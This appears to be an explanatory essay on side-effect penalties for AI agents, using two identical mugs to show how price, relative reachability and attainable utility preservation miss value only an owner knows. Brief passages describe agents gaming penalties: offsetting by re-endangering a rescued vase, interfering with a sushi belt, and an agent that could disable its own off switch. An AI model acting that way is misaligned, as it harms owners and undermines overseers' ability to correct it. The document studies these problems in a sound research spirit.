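# Side-effect penalties and the value only an owner can see

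## What value can a side-effect penalty miss?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes something that its task did not require it to change. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because nobody can list in advance everything in a house, an office or a file system that a machine should leave alone. A penalty can protect a valued thing only if the agent has information that distinguishes it from things that do not matter, and often the agent has none. For example, a mug that a woman got from her late father can look and cost the same as one from a shop, but she would grieve only if she lost her father's.

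### Reward and the general form of the penalty

Reward is a number that scores what an agent does at each step. The standard model of a task with rewards is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, which are the ways the world can be; actions; transition probabilities, which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state; and a reward function R(s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and designers look for one with the highest expected total reward. They usually describe a state by its features, variables such as whether a door is open, where the robot stands or whether a vase is whole.

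A reward function need not mention most of these features. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Suppose that delivery adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. The straight route takes 10 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour around it takes 12. The straight route yields 0.90 and the detour 0.88, so the best policy under this reward breaks the vase. This happens because the reward function has no term for the vase, not because a designer decided it was worthless. Amodei and colleagues concluded more generally that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, and that an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

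The designer can of course add a fine for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the list has no natural end. Hence the appeal of one general penalty:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · D(s, a)

Here R scores the task, D measures the side effects of the action, and the weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of side effect. The robot still breaks the vase if λ is zero, and it may never leave its corner if λ is very large. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that the right balance depends on how much the user will tolerate and is hard to find when the task and side effects are measured in different units.

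What D should count is less obvious than the formula suggests. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption that the agent's objective does not require. If a robot breaks a vase it could have gone around, that is a side effect, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not. This definition does not depend on whether anybody minds. Saisubramanian and colleagues define *negative* side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, so their definition does depend on what people want. Amodei and colleagues had earlier made a similar point, describing avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others and saying there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

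Many researchers have nonetheless tried to compute D without information about what people want, using how much the agent changes the world or changes what can be done in it. Such a penalty is called an impact measure. *Concrete Problems* argues that people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disruption is more likely to be bad than good. This is a reasonable claim about averages, but it doesn't help identify the one mug on a shelf that matters. The problem has also spread beyond robots. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) places the early penalties in the same line of research as recent work on language-model agents, which act by calling software tools.

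Saisubramanian and colleagues separate the ability to observe an effect from the ability to tell that it is unwelcome, which the formula combines. An agent may observe the scratch it has just made on a wall without having any information that the scratch is unwelcome, and perceiving the scratch better would not supply that information. Similarly, a robot that has thrown away one of the mugs can register that it is gone without knowing that the loss is unwelcome.

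### Owner-specific value and invisible value

The worth of the father's mug is owner-specific, because the mug has this worth for only one person. It is also invisible, meaning that it leaves no trace in what the agent can observe. These two properties need not occur together. One test for invisibility is to imagine two worlds that differ only in which of two things the owner values. If the agent's observations are the same in both worlds, any D computed from them is also the same, and no choice of λ will change that. The robot can still distinguish the mug on the left from the mug on the right, but it has no information about which one is the father's.

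The value an object has only to its owner can be quite visible. A lopsided clay bowl with "for Grandad" scratched into it in a child's handwriting is worth nothing to a dealer but a great deal to the grandfather, and a camera can record every clue to that value.

Conversely, value can be invisible even when nearly everyone shares it. Fortune (2025) reported on James Howells, who spent 12 years seeking permission to search a landfill in Newport, Britain, for an old hard drive that he says contains nearly $750 million worth of Bitcoin. A judge ruled against him. The drive looks like any other discarded drive, but most people would want it if they knew what was on it.

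An experiment on exact copies gives a subtler case. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that duplicates any object perfectly, and then to value an original and its duplicate. The score ran from 0 to 100 and combined estimated price, the wish to own the object and whether it belonged in a museum. Americans gave a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy 78.5 and its duplicate 28.6. For a moon rock, the figures were about 80 and 49 among Americans, and 76 and 44 among Indians. These differences did not come from sentimental attachment to the respondents' own possessions, and inspecting the two sweaters would not explain the gap between them. Indians valued the original sweater at about 60 and the copy at 49, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a larger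 replication, which used a sweater of the respondent's favourite living celebrity, Indians did prefer the original, but by less than Americans did. A designer adding one standard premium for "has a history" to D would therefore have trouble choosing the number.

Sentimental value tends to have both properties, and its definition explains why. According to Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, a thing has sentimental value when it is valuable for its own sake because of certain relations. It may have belonged to, come from or been used by somebody within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love, or it may have played a part in a significant experience. The same object would lack this value if its owner had merely found it. In the Blog of the APA's *On Sentimental Value* (2025), Gaïa Vu Ngoc gives the example of a grandmother's necklace, which an identical necklace from a shop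 could not replace. The relations that give an object sentimental value are to people and to the past, and they need not leave any mark on it.

A household robot should expect to encounter such objects. Vu Ngoc cites research in which people said what they would save from a burning house, and about a third of the answers were photos, gifts, heirlooms and similar items. Cesur Soysal, Prigerson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement*, found that 83.2% of 250 bereaved adults had kept an emotionally significant belonging of the person who died. Their sample was mostly women, with a mean age of 26, and psychology students did much of the recruiting, so the exact percentage may not carry over to other groups.

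### What is hidden, and would a better sensor find it?

Value may be invisible to the agent because the agent lacks a physical fact, a history, a person's attitude or a context. These cases call for different remedies.

A closed box on the shelf may hold packing paper or somebody's passport. Its contents are a physical fact about the present, so better sensing can reveal them. The robot can weigh the box, scan it or lift the lid. The contents of Howells's hard drive are the same kind of fact, since a machine that found the drive in working condition could read them.

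A side-effect penalty can miss value that comes from an object's history. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Hood and Bloom showed young children a "copying machine" that was really a conjuror's cabinet, where an accomplice slipped in a replica from behind. When the experimenters told six-year-olds that a goblet was special because of its precious metal, the children valued the copy as much as the original. When they said it had once belonged to the Queen, the children valued the original more. A sensor could check the metal, but the Queen's ownership is in the past. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

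Even with a sharper camera, the robot could not tell who gave the mug by looking at it today. To learn the mug's history, it needs a record or a person who remembers. A camera in the kitchen on the day the father handed the mug over might have captured that record.

Even a full record would leave open whether the owner cares. Fletcher admits that his definition does not explain why the same sort of relation creates sentimental value in some cases and not in others, and he argues that the value can outlast the love that gave rise to it. In the bereavement study, about one person in six had kept no such object. Vu Ngoc describes the opposite, a person who fills boxes with old, broken things because each of them means something. So if a father gave his two daughters a mug each on the same morning, only one of the mugs might still matter to its owner. Her attitude is a fact about her, so a sensor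 pointed at the mug cannot detect it, and a sensor pointed at her can at best gather evidence of it. Some of the bereaved regularly touched or smelled what they had kept, which a patient observer would notice, but others may leave a treasured thing at the back of a cupboard for years.

Context is the hardest of the four to classify. A heap of papers on a desk may be in working order, with the next bill to pay on top and a query for the accountant turned sideways. A robot that squares and files the heap loses no sheet but ruins the arrangement, even though every physical detail was visible. People make this mistake too. NDTV reported that a volunteer at the Keelung Museum of Art in Taiwan wiped 40 years of dust off a mirror, and the dust was part of an artwork by Chen Sung-chih. Cleaning a hallway mirror at home would have been helpful. The label or the rest of the room might have alerted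 the volunteer, but a closer look at the dust would not have. A sensor with a wider view or a longer memory can therefore recover part of the missing context, but the rest depends on what somebody is using the arrangement for.

For *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) generated 8,707 household images in which a robot must choose between actions that serve different human values. In one, the robot is clearing a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner has paused over an open box of personal mementos. Each image has a written context, with details such as the robot's task and what it has already done, because the picture alone may not show what an action means for the people in it.

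Better object recognition would not reveal the value of the father's mug, which depends on both a hidden history and a hidden attitude. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) opens with a robot that serves coffee in the wrong mug because it lacks information about which one is the user's. Current vision-language models, which interpret images together with text, can recognise the objects on a table, but Hu and colleagues note that they cannot reliably infer such personal facts from appearance alone. More capable models will presumably make better use of any clues, but there may be none when two mugs are identical.

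### Two mugs on a shelf

Consider a robot with the task of clearing a shelf on which two identical mugs stand. Each would cost 8 dollars to replace. One is the father's and the owner cherishes it; she has no use for the other. Whatever the robot clears goes into the rubbish and does not come back. The outcomes have these values for the owner, in units of her own welfare and not in dollars:

| What happens to a mug | Value to the owner |
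|---|---|
| The robot removes the unwanted mug | +1 |
| The robot destroys the cherished mug | −500 |
| The robot leaves a mug on the shelf | 0 |

The robot knows only the probability *p* that a given mug is cherished, which is the same for both mugs. It does not know that exactly one of them matters. The figure of 500 is arbitrary, but it should be finite. Fletcher observes that people refuse to swap a sentimental possession for a slightly better source of pleasure, but would probably give it up for a large enough good and reasonably regret the loss.

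Suppose the designer rewards the robot with 1 for each mug it clears. The robot clears both and collects 2, while the owner gets 1 − 500 = −499. Now add a penalty *D* for each mug destroyed, weighted by λ. The robot clears a mug when λ*D* is less than 1, and it treats both mugs the same way because they are alike in everything that enters into *D*. If λ is low, the robot throws both away and the owner gets −499; if λ is high, it leaves both and the owner gets 0. No value of λ produces the owner's best outcome of +1, in which the robot clears only the unwanted mug. Setting the penalty at the expected loss of 500*p* per mug doesn't help, because it makes the robot equally more cautious about both mugs, and the penalty needs information that distinguishes them.

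It could come from a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to go with value. Price is the obvious one, and an impact measure uses another, the amount of change. Proxies are easy to use and require nothing of the owner, but neither of these distinguishes the two mugs, since both cost 8 dollars and breaking either changes the room by the same amount.

The robot could also watch people. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that works out who owns what in a shared office by watching people handle things over a long period, without labels or dialogue. *Whose Is This?* (2026) combines a history of who used an object with background information about the users, and the robot asks only when its estimate of the owner remains uncertain. Both systems infer who owns an object, not how attached the owner is to it. The two mugs have the same owner, so a robot that was sure of this would have no reason to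 ask about either.

The robot can still ask the owner, who knows which mug is which and can usually tell it in a few words. Amodei and colleagues describe an imaginary office-cleaning robot that should treat a stray cellphone differently from a stray candy wrapper, and could check by asking people whether they had lost anything. They add that such checks might have to be relatively infrequent.

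## Can a price stand in for what a thing means to its owner?

The simplest penalty a designer could try sets D equal to the cost of replacing whatever the robot destroys. The robot can look up the price of a mug it recognises and compare damage to vases, sockets and walls in money, without asking the owner anything.

D is 8 for each of the two mugs on the shelf. If one dollar counts as one unit of the owner's welfare, λ is 1 and clearing a mug scores 1 − 8 = −7, so the robot leaves both where they are. The father's mug survives only because the reward for clearing it is so small. If the designer had set the reward at 10 per mug, the robot would score 10 − 8 = +2 for each and throw both away. The penalty of 8 is wrong for both mugs, because removing the unwanted one raises the owner's welfare by 1 and destroying the other lowers it by 500.

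Prices can also put two losses in the wrong order. Suppose a 30-dollar vase stands next to the father's mug, and the robot cannot reach the back of the shelf without knocking one of them off. The owner would replace the vase without regret, but the robot will knock off the mug because the penalty is 8 for the mug and 30 for the vase.

### What people would pay and what they would accept

An economist might reply that a shop price was never meant to measure an owner's loss. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get a thing, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to part with it. A robot that destroys a possession takes it from its owner, so willingness to accept is the closer measure of the harm. In standard economic theory, the two amounts should be nearly equal for cheap goods such as mugs, because gaining or losing one hardly changes a person's wealth.

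Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, compared the prices that owners and buyers put on coffee mugs that sold for 6 dollars at the Cornell University bookstore. They gave a mug to every other student in a class of 44. For each price on a list, the owners marked whether they would sell and the others whether they would buy, knowing that one of four rounds would count for real money. Since chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round, but only between one and four did. The median owner wanted 5.25 dollars in every round, while the median buyer offered 2.75 in the first and 2.25 after that. The same students had just traded tokens that they could redeem for cash, and those markets worked almost exactly as the theory predicts.

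A later experiment with 77 students added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and picked between receiving one and receiving money. Choosers and owners had the same options, since both would leave with either a mug or cash. But the median owner valued the mug at 7.12 dollars and the median chooser at 3.12, close to the buyers' 2.87. So most of the gap between owners and buyers came from reluctance to give the mug up, and little from reluctance to spend. Thaler had earlier named this tendency to value a thing more once one owns it the endowment effect.

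Kahneman and colleagues did not attribute the endowment effect to sentiment. They allowed that sentimental attachment could raise the value of things people have owned for a long time, but their students had only just received the mugs. They also pointed out that an owner has no reason to hold out for more than the price of a perfect substitute. In the Cornell class, the median owner valued the mug at $5.25 and the bookstore sold it for $6, so replacement cost would have covered a typical student's loss, even with the endowment effect included.

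A designer might still want to correct for ownership by multiplying every price by a standard ratio. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies that reported both willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Willingness to accept was on average 7.17 times willingness to pay, although the median ratio was only 2.60. The average was 2.92 for ordinary private goods, such as mugs and pens, and about 10 for health, safety and public goods. In general, the less a thing resembled an ordinary market good, the higher the ratio. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary goods than for public ones, and found that it shrinks when people have experience of valuing the good.

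These ratios are too small to fix the penalty. Multiplying 8 dollars by 2.92 gives about 23, and multiplying it by 7.17 gives about 57, still far below 500. Horowitz and McConnell had no category for heirlooms, so we don't know the right multiplier for the father's mug. The robot would also need to apply it to that mug and not to the other.

### Does the gap come from confusion?

Some economists suspect that the gap arises because people misunderstand how an experiment turns their answers into a sale. In one common procedure, each owner names the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the owner's figure, the owner sells at the drawn price. Otherwise, the owner keeps the mug. People who are used to haggling may name an inflated figure, even though it cannot raise the price and can only make them miss a sale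 they would have welcomed.

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately, and trained people extensively in the procedure before asking about mugs. They found no significant gap. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and also found none for mugs, but they found one for lotteries. The same gap appeared in lottery data that Plott and Zeiler had collected but not published. In a reply, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) said that the lotteries were only practice and that the answers showed signs of confusion. They conceded that their abstract should have been worded differently, but said they had never claimed to remove every gap.

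Even the result for mugs is now in doubt. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate it with the same kind of training, but the gap persisted. This was true even among participants who never made a plainly inferior choice in the practice rounds, which is hard to explain if confusion is the main cause. Horowitz and McConnell had found larger ratios in experiments that gave people a reason to answer truthfully, while Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones. On balance the gap looks real, but its size depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks.

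*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) reports a more awkward finding for a designer. In the study, 4,000 American adults both bought and sold lottery tickets. The usual gap between buying and selling prices appeared in every subgroup, but a person's buying price was almost no help in predicting their selling price, and measurement noise did not explain this. The result may not carry over to goods such as mugs, and two small earlier studies in Horowitz and McConnell's review found modest positive correlations of 0.24 and 0.35. Still, a ratio that holds on average may be badly wrong for the particular owner a robot works for.

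### What sentiment adds to ownership

The people who valued the mugs in these experiments had no history with them. Yang (2015), in *Sentimental Value and Its Influence on Hedonic Adaptation*, defined sentimental value much as Fletcher did, as separate from the value of an object's features. Yang also checked the definition against what ordinary consumers mean by the term and found that it largely fits.

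Yang then studied how such value changes over time. People usually enjoy what they own less as they get used to it, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Participants got used to Christmas gifts more slowly than to things they had bought themselves at Christmas, and the gifts had more sentimental value. Gifts and purchases may differ in other ways, so Yang also held the object constant, and in one experiment created sentimental value in the laboratory and tracked its effect for up to nine months. People's enjoyment of an object's features declined for all items, but sentimental value usually did not.

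Market prices tend to follow an object's features. A ten-year-old mug with a faded glaze would sell for less than a new one, so a penalty based on its second-hand price would shrink every year, even if the daughter valued her father's mug as much as ever. Using the replacement cost would avoid that problem, but it still wouldn't reflect the mug's connection to her father. However, Yang measured enjoyment, not grief, and a person may stop noticing a mug that they would still be distraught to lose.

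*Our possessions, our selves* (Ferraro, Escalas and Bettman, 2010) examines grief over lost possessions. It builds on the consumer researcher Russell Belk's 1988 argument that some possessions become part of the self, so that their owner thinks of them less as "mine" than as "me". If so, losing one means losing part of oneself. Ferraro and colleagues asked 137 adults to recall losing a cherished possession. The answers included a diamond ring, but also a towel and an umbrella. The more closely people linked the object to who they were, the more distress they reported. People linked an object more closely to themselves when it stood for something their self-worth depended on, as a diploma may for one person and a wedding ring for another. This may partly explain why two sisters can get the same mug from their father and only one of them treasures it.

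A second study asked people to imagine losing a special possession. Its monetary value did not affect how strongly they linked it to their identity, which was the part of attachment associated with distress in the first study, but it did affect other parts. Both studies relied on remembered or imagined losses, so they do not show how much anyone would grieve at the time of a real loss.

### What a photograph can save

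If the father's mug is precious because of what it brings to mind, perhaps something else could serve as the reminder. *Can Encouraging Picture-Taking Increase Donations of Used Goods?* (Winterich, Reczek and Irwin, 2018) describes a test of this idea at Pennsylvania State University. The researchers put up signs for an end-of-year donation drive in eight halls of residence that housed more than 800 students. In four halls, the signs also suggested photographing sentimental items before giving them away. According to the researchers' account in The Conversation, students in those halls donated 1,098 items, 35% more than the 815 donated in the other four. In a second drive, held in six all-female halls when fewer than half of the students were moving out, the difference was 15%.

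These counts covered all donations, so some of the extra items may have been ordinary clutter. Nobody recorded how many students took a photograph. There were only eight halls, and students in the same hall influence each other. Other parts of the research make the explanation more credible. *Keeping the memory but not the possession* (2017), the journal article on the same project, reports laboratory experiments in which preserving the memory of an object made people more willing to part with it by reducing their feeling of losing part of their identity. Photographing things without sentimental value made no difference to whether people parted with them. At a thrift store, donors who received an instant photograph of their sentimental item reported less of this loss than donors who did not.

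Irwin told Dawson, in *Desire to Declutter?*, that people fear they will forget the memory if they get rid of the object. Taking a picture, or even thinking about taking one, helps them separate the two, although probably nobody will look at the picture again. For these owners, at least part of the object's value is that it helps them keep a memory. An 8-dollar replacement mug would not restore that memory, but a free photograph might preserve some of it. The price of a substitute is therefore a poor guide even to what would make up for the loss.

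This does not mean that a robot may photograph the father's mug and throw it away. The students and donors chose what to part with, and they gave it to somebody who could use it. Winterich and colleagues did not test whether photographs make it easier to throw a keepsake away, as the robot does. They suspect that photographs would not help, because discarding a prized possession might feel too much like discarding the memory.

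Some owners also want the thing itself. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deco*, interviewed nine adults aged 20 to 32 about an object they were attached to, in most cases a soft toy. Five were attached to that particular object and their history with it. One would have accepted another of the same form. For the other three, the object gave access to a story or stood for a bond with another person, as with a keychain from a friend. All nine were recruited because they had such an object, and the sample is too small to show how common each kind of attachment is. But the interviews show that owners may differ in how they rank a replica, a photograph and the original, and nobody can learn any of this from the object's price.

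### Owners who will not name a price

The robot might ask the owner to name a figure instead of looking one up, but many people dislike the question. Winterich and colleagues found that people were reluctant to sell sentimental possessions whether or not they had photographed them first. The researchers tentatively suggest that people do not want to put a monetary value on things they cherish. Giving the object away avoids this problem because nobody has to say what it is worth.

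Economists' data partly conceal this reluctance. Horowitz and McConnell report that a few studies asked people how much they would accept and then dropped everyone who would not trade on any terms, so the averages from those studies are too low. In one survey about safety, 81% of respondents refused to trade on any terms, and Horowitz and McConnell left that survey out of their analysis. Such averages exclude the owners whom a side-effect penalty should most take into account.

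An owner who refuses to name a price may be expressing a view about money, or disgust at being asked to trade on a father's memory, so her refusal doesn't mean that the object has infinite value. If the penalty treated it as infinite, the robot would let the house flood to save a mug. But the refusal is still informative. If she would take a dollar for one mug and won't discuss selling the other, the robot can infer that it should leave the second mug on the shelf.

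Even when owners are willing to name a price, that price also depends on how much money they have. A rich owner and a poor one who would grieve equally may offer very different sums to save the same kind of mug, because the poor one can't pay as much. Willingness to accept isn't limited by what an owner can pay, but a thousand dollars still means more to the poorer owner. A robot that served both in a shared house and compared their figures would tend to protect the rich owner's mug first.

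### How courts value a keepsake

Courts have had to put figures on such losses for centuries. In the United States, the usual compensation for destroyed personal property is its market value at the time of the loss. When property has hardly any market, such as worn clothes or family photographs, many courts instead award what it was worth to the owner. Even then, they usually exclude sentimental value because it is hard to verify, the claimant has a reason to exaggerate it, and the person who did the damage could seldom have known about it.

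Value to the owner can be hard to separate from sentiment. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979), a couple had left 32 reels of home movies at a shop for splicing and never got them back. The Supreme Court of Washington upheld an award of $7,500, far more than blank film would have cost, but said that "unusual sentimental value" did not count. The Supreme Court of Texas had gone further in *Brown v. Frontier Theatres* (1963), after a fire destroyed a family's heirlooms, including a wedding veil. It allowed compensation for sentimental value because that was the main value such things had. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), the same court refused to extend this exception to a family dog that an animal shelter had put down by mistake.

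A court can also avoid the valuation by ordering the object's return, if it still exists, instead of awarding money. The English Court of Chancery did this in *Pusey v. Pusey* (1684) for an ancient horn that had come down through a family with its land. Horowitz and McConnell mention a related debate about whether the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up justifies compensating landowners above market value when the state takes their land for public use.

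The reasons for the market-value rule apply less well to a household robot. A court excludes sentiment partly to protect a defendant from having to pay large damages that nobody could have foreseen and that the claimant may have inflated. When an owner tells her robot to leave a mug alone, nobody has to pay damages, and she gains little by exaggerating. She can also speak up before the mug is thrown away, when protecting it takes almost no effort. A designer who copied the legal rule into D would be adopting a compromise made for disputes between strangers over damage already done.

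### Where a price works

Price is a reasonable guide to the owner's loss for much of what a robot might break. If it smashes a drinking glass that the shop still sells, she loses roughly the price plus the trouble of buying another. Replacement cost is an approximate upper limit on the harm whenever a perfect substitute is available and the owner would accept it. Winterich and colleagues note that people often keep unsentimental things out of frugality, so money is close to the actual reason for keeping those things.

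Resale value can set a lower limit on what an object is worth to its owner. If she could easily have sold a camera for 400 dollars, destroying it costs her at least about that much, whether or not she was fond of it. A designer can use this amount as a minimum penalty, which would stop a robot from treating an expensive camera like an empty box. The minimum depends on the robot identifying the object correctly, and it would not have protected Howells's hard drive.

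The father's mug and the other mug both have a minimum of this kind, perhaps a dollar at a jumble sale. But the father's mug lacks the upper limit, because its owner would not accept the other mug in its place, even though it is a perfect physical substitute and stands next to it on the shelf.

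## Why do impact measures treat identical objects alike?

An impact measure depends on change, so the agent receives the same penalty for smashing a vase whether the vase would sell for 3 dollars or 3,000. The measure also leaves out what the vase means to its owner, unless the designer finds a way to include it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately:

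D = d(s, s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number. As before, the agent maximises its task reward minus λ · D.

### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a small grid world representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a customer eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt. Eating a dish is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to prevent it, which the researchers call interference. A home robot with the same baseline would have a reason to stop its owner from giving her father's mug to her sister.

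The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing all along. It removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead to what researchers call offsetting. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that was about to destroy it. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase was broken in the baseline.

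*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Under this stepwise inaction baseline, a vase the agent has already rescued stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back in danger. The designer must then simulate beyond the next step, because a vase dropped from a tall building is still whole one step later.

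Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a flaw in this fix. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The simulation penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, and the robot gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore went back to running the baseline from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider both options unsatisfactory, because people want an agent to undo some of its effects, such as an open door, but not the results of its task. They also point out that doing nothing is not always safe, since an agent that does nothing while driving a car on a motorway will probably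 crash.

In the shelf example, the choice of baseline doesn't affect which mug the robot protects. Nobody else touches the mugs, so both are intact in every baseline when the robot begins. Any difference in how the robot treats them must come from the deviation measure.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' deviation measure depends on which states the agent can still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

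Reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reachability is 1 if the world is already in state y, a little less if y is a few steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If γ is exactly 1, the number of steps stops mattering and only the chance of ever getting there counts. Relative reachability is then

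d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(s′, y) − Reach(s, y), 0),

where the sum runs over every possible state y and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the designer asks how much harder it is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and averages the losses. Gains do not cancel losses.

A simpler measure would penalise the agent only for making the baseline unreachable. But some tasks require an irreversible step, and after that step the measure adds no penalty for further damage. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect". In one grid world, a box blocks the agent's path and the agent can only push it. Pushing it sideways takes a little longer but leaves it movable, while pushing it down traps it permanently in a corner. Neither route allows an exact return to the start, so agents with the simpler measure took the shorter route whichever baseline they had. Pushing the box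 into the corner makes more states unreachable, and agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

### The two mugs and a trip to the shop

The shelf has four possible states, since each of the two mugs is either intact or destroyed. At the start the robot can bring about all four. With γ set to 1, the penalties are:

| What the robot destroys | States it can no longer reach | D |
|---|---|---|
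| The father's mug | Both intact; only the father's intact | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| The other mug | Both intact; only the other intact | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Both mugs | Every state with an intact mug | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The formula counts states, and each mug is intact in exactly two of them. Swapping the mugs changes nothing in the sum.

If the robot earns 1 for each mug it clears, clearing both scores 2 − 0.75λ and clearing one scores 1 − 0.5λ. The robot clears both when λ is below about 2.67 and neither when λ is above it. No value of λ leads it to clear just one, because the second mug adds less to the penalty than the first. On a shelf of ten mugs, destroying the first would add 0.5 to D and destroying the tenth would add less than 0.001. A mild form of the "what the hell effect" therefore remains, and the last surviving mug gets the least protection, even if it is the one from the father.

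Now suppose the robot can order a new mug from the shop for 8 dollars, and its model of the world records only whether there is a mug on the left and whether there is one on the right. If the robot throws away the father's mug, it can still reach the state "mug on the left" by buying a replacement. All four states remain reachable, so D is zero. In the model, the robot can fully reverse what it has done.

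Discounting helps only a little. If γ is 0.99 and getting a replacement takes 20 steps, destroying either mug gives a D of about 0.09, compared with about 0.5 when there is no shop. With a shop nearby, D essentially reflects how long it takes to replace the mug, so it leaves out the connection to the father for the same reason that the price of 8 dollars did.

A more detailed model that tracked each individual mug would raise both penalties together. The shop's mug would count as a different object, so the state with the original could not be restored, and D for the father's mug would return to 0.5. D for the unwanted mug would return to 0.5 for the same reason. Only a feature that marks one mug as the father's could help to separate the penalties, and it would need more weight than a feature that records a chip in the other mug's glaze.

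Relative reachability detects some swaps. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. An agent that destroyed a vase and left a dish of sushi in its place might have as many options as before, so its empowerment could stay the same. The relative reachability penalty would still rise, because the measure compares states one by one and the agent can no longer reach the states with the vase. But it can detect this swap only because a vase and a dish of sushi have different descriptions in the model.

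Recent work on language-model agents uses similar definitions of reversibility. Classical planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state, and *POLAR* (2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with a graded score. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. Under both definitions, someone must decide what counts as restoring or compensating, and a robot and an owner may decide differently about a keepsake. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes how an agent can also learn reversibility from the order in which observations usually occur. In a kitchen where mugs break and new ones arrive, such an agent would learn that losing a mug is reversible.

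Krakovna concedes in her plain-language account of the measure that people may care about some effects even if these do not reduce future options. Losing the father's mug is such an effect whenever the model treats a replacement as the same option.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action a now and pursued the goal as well as possible afterwards. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

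D(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The top line adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. The bottom line puts the result on a common scale. The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent penalized only for losses could disable its own off switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve. Krakovna and colleagues note the drawback that penalizing gains also discourages the agent from improving things.

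Turner and colleagues argue that goals unrelated to the task can help prevent side effects because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and breaking equipment interferes with everything people make with it. If such damage affects most goals, it probably affects the correct one too, even though nobody has written that one down. In one of their grid worlds, five randomly drawn auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

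Suppose the two auxiliary goals on the shelf are to keep the left mug intact and to keep the right one intact. Destroying either mug first gives a D of about 0.5, because it removes one of two equal abilities. Destroying the second then gives a D of about 1, because it removes the only ability left. With λ at 1.5, the robot clears one mug and stops. This improves on relative reachability in one respect, because the robot does part of its job and leaves one mug intact. But it has no reason to prefer either mug, and if it picks at random, the owner's expected value is (1 − 500)/2 = −249.5.

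Random auxiliary goals would not fix this. A single random goal may well give the left mug more weight than the right, and the robot would then protect the left one, even though the father's mug is equally likely to be the one on the right.

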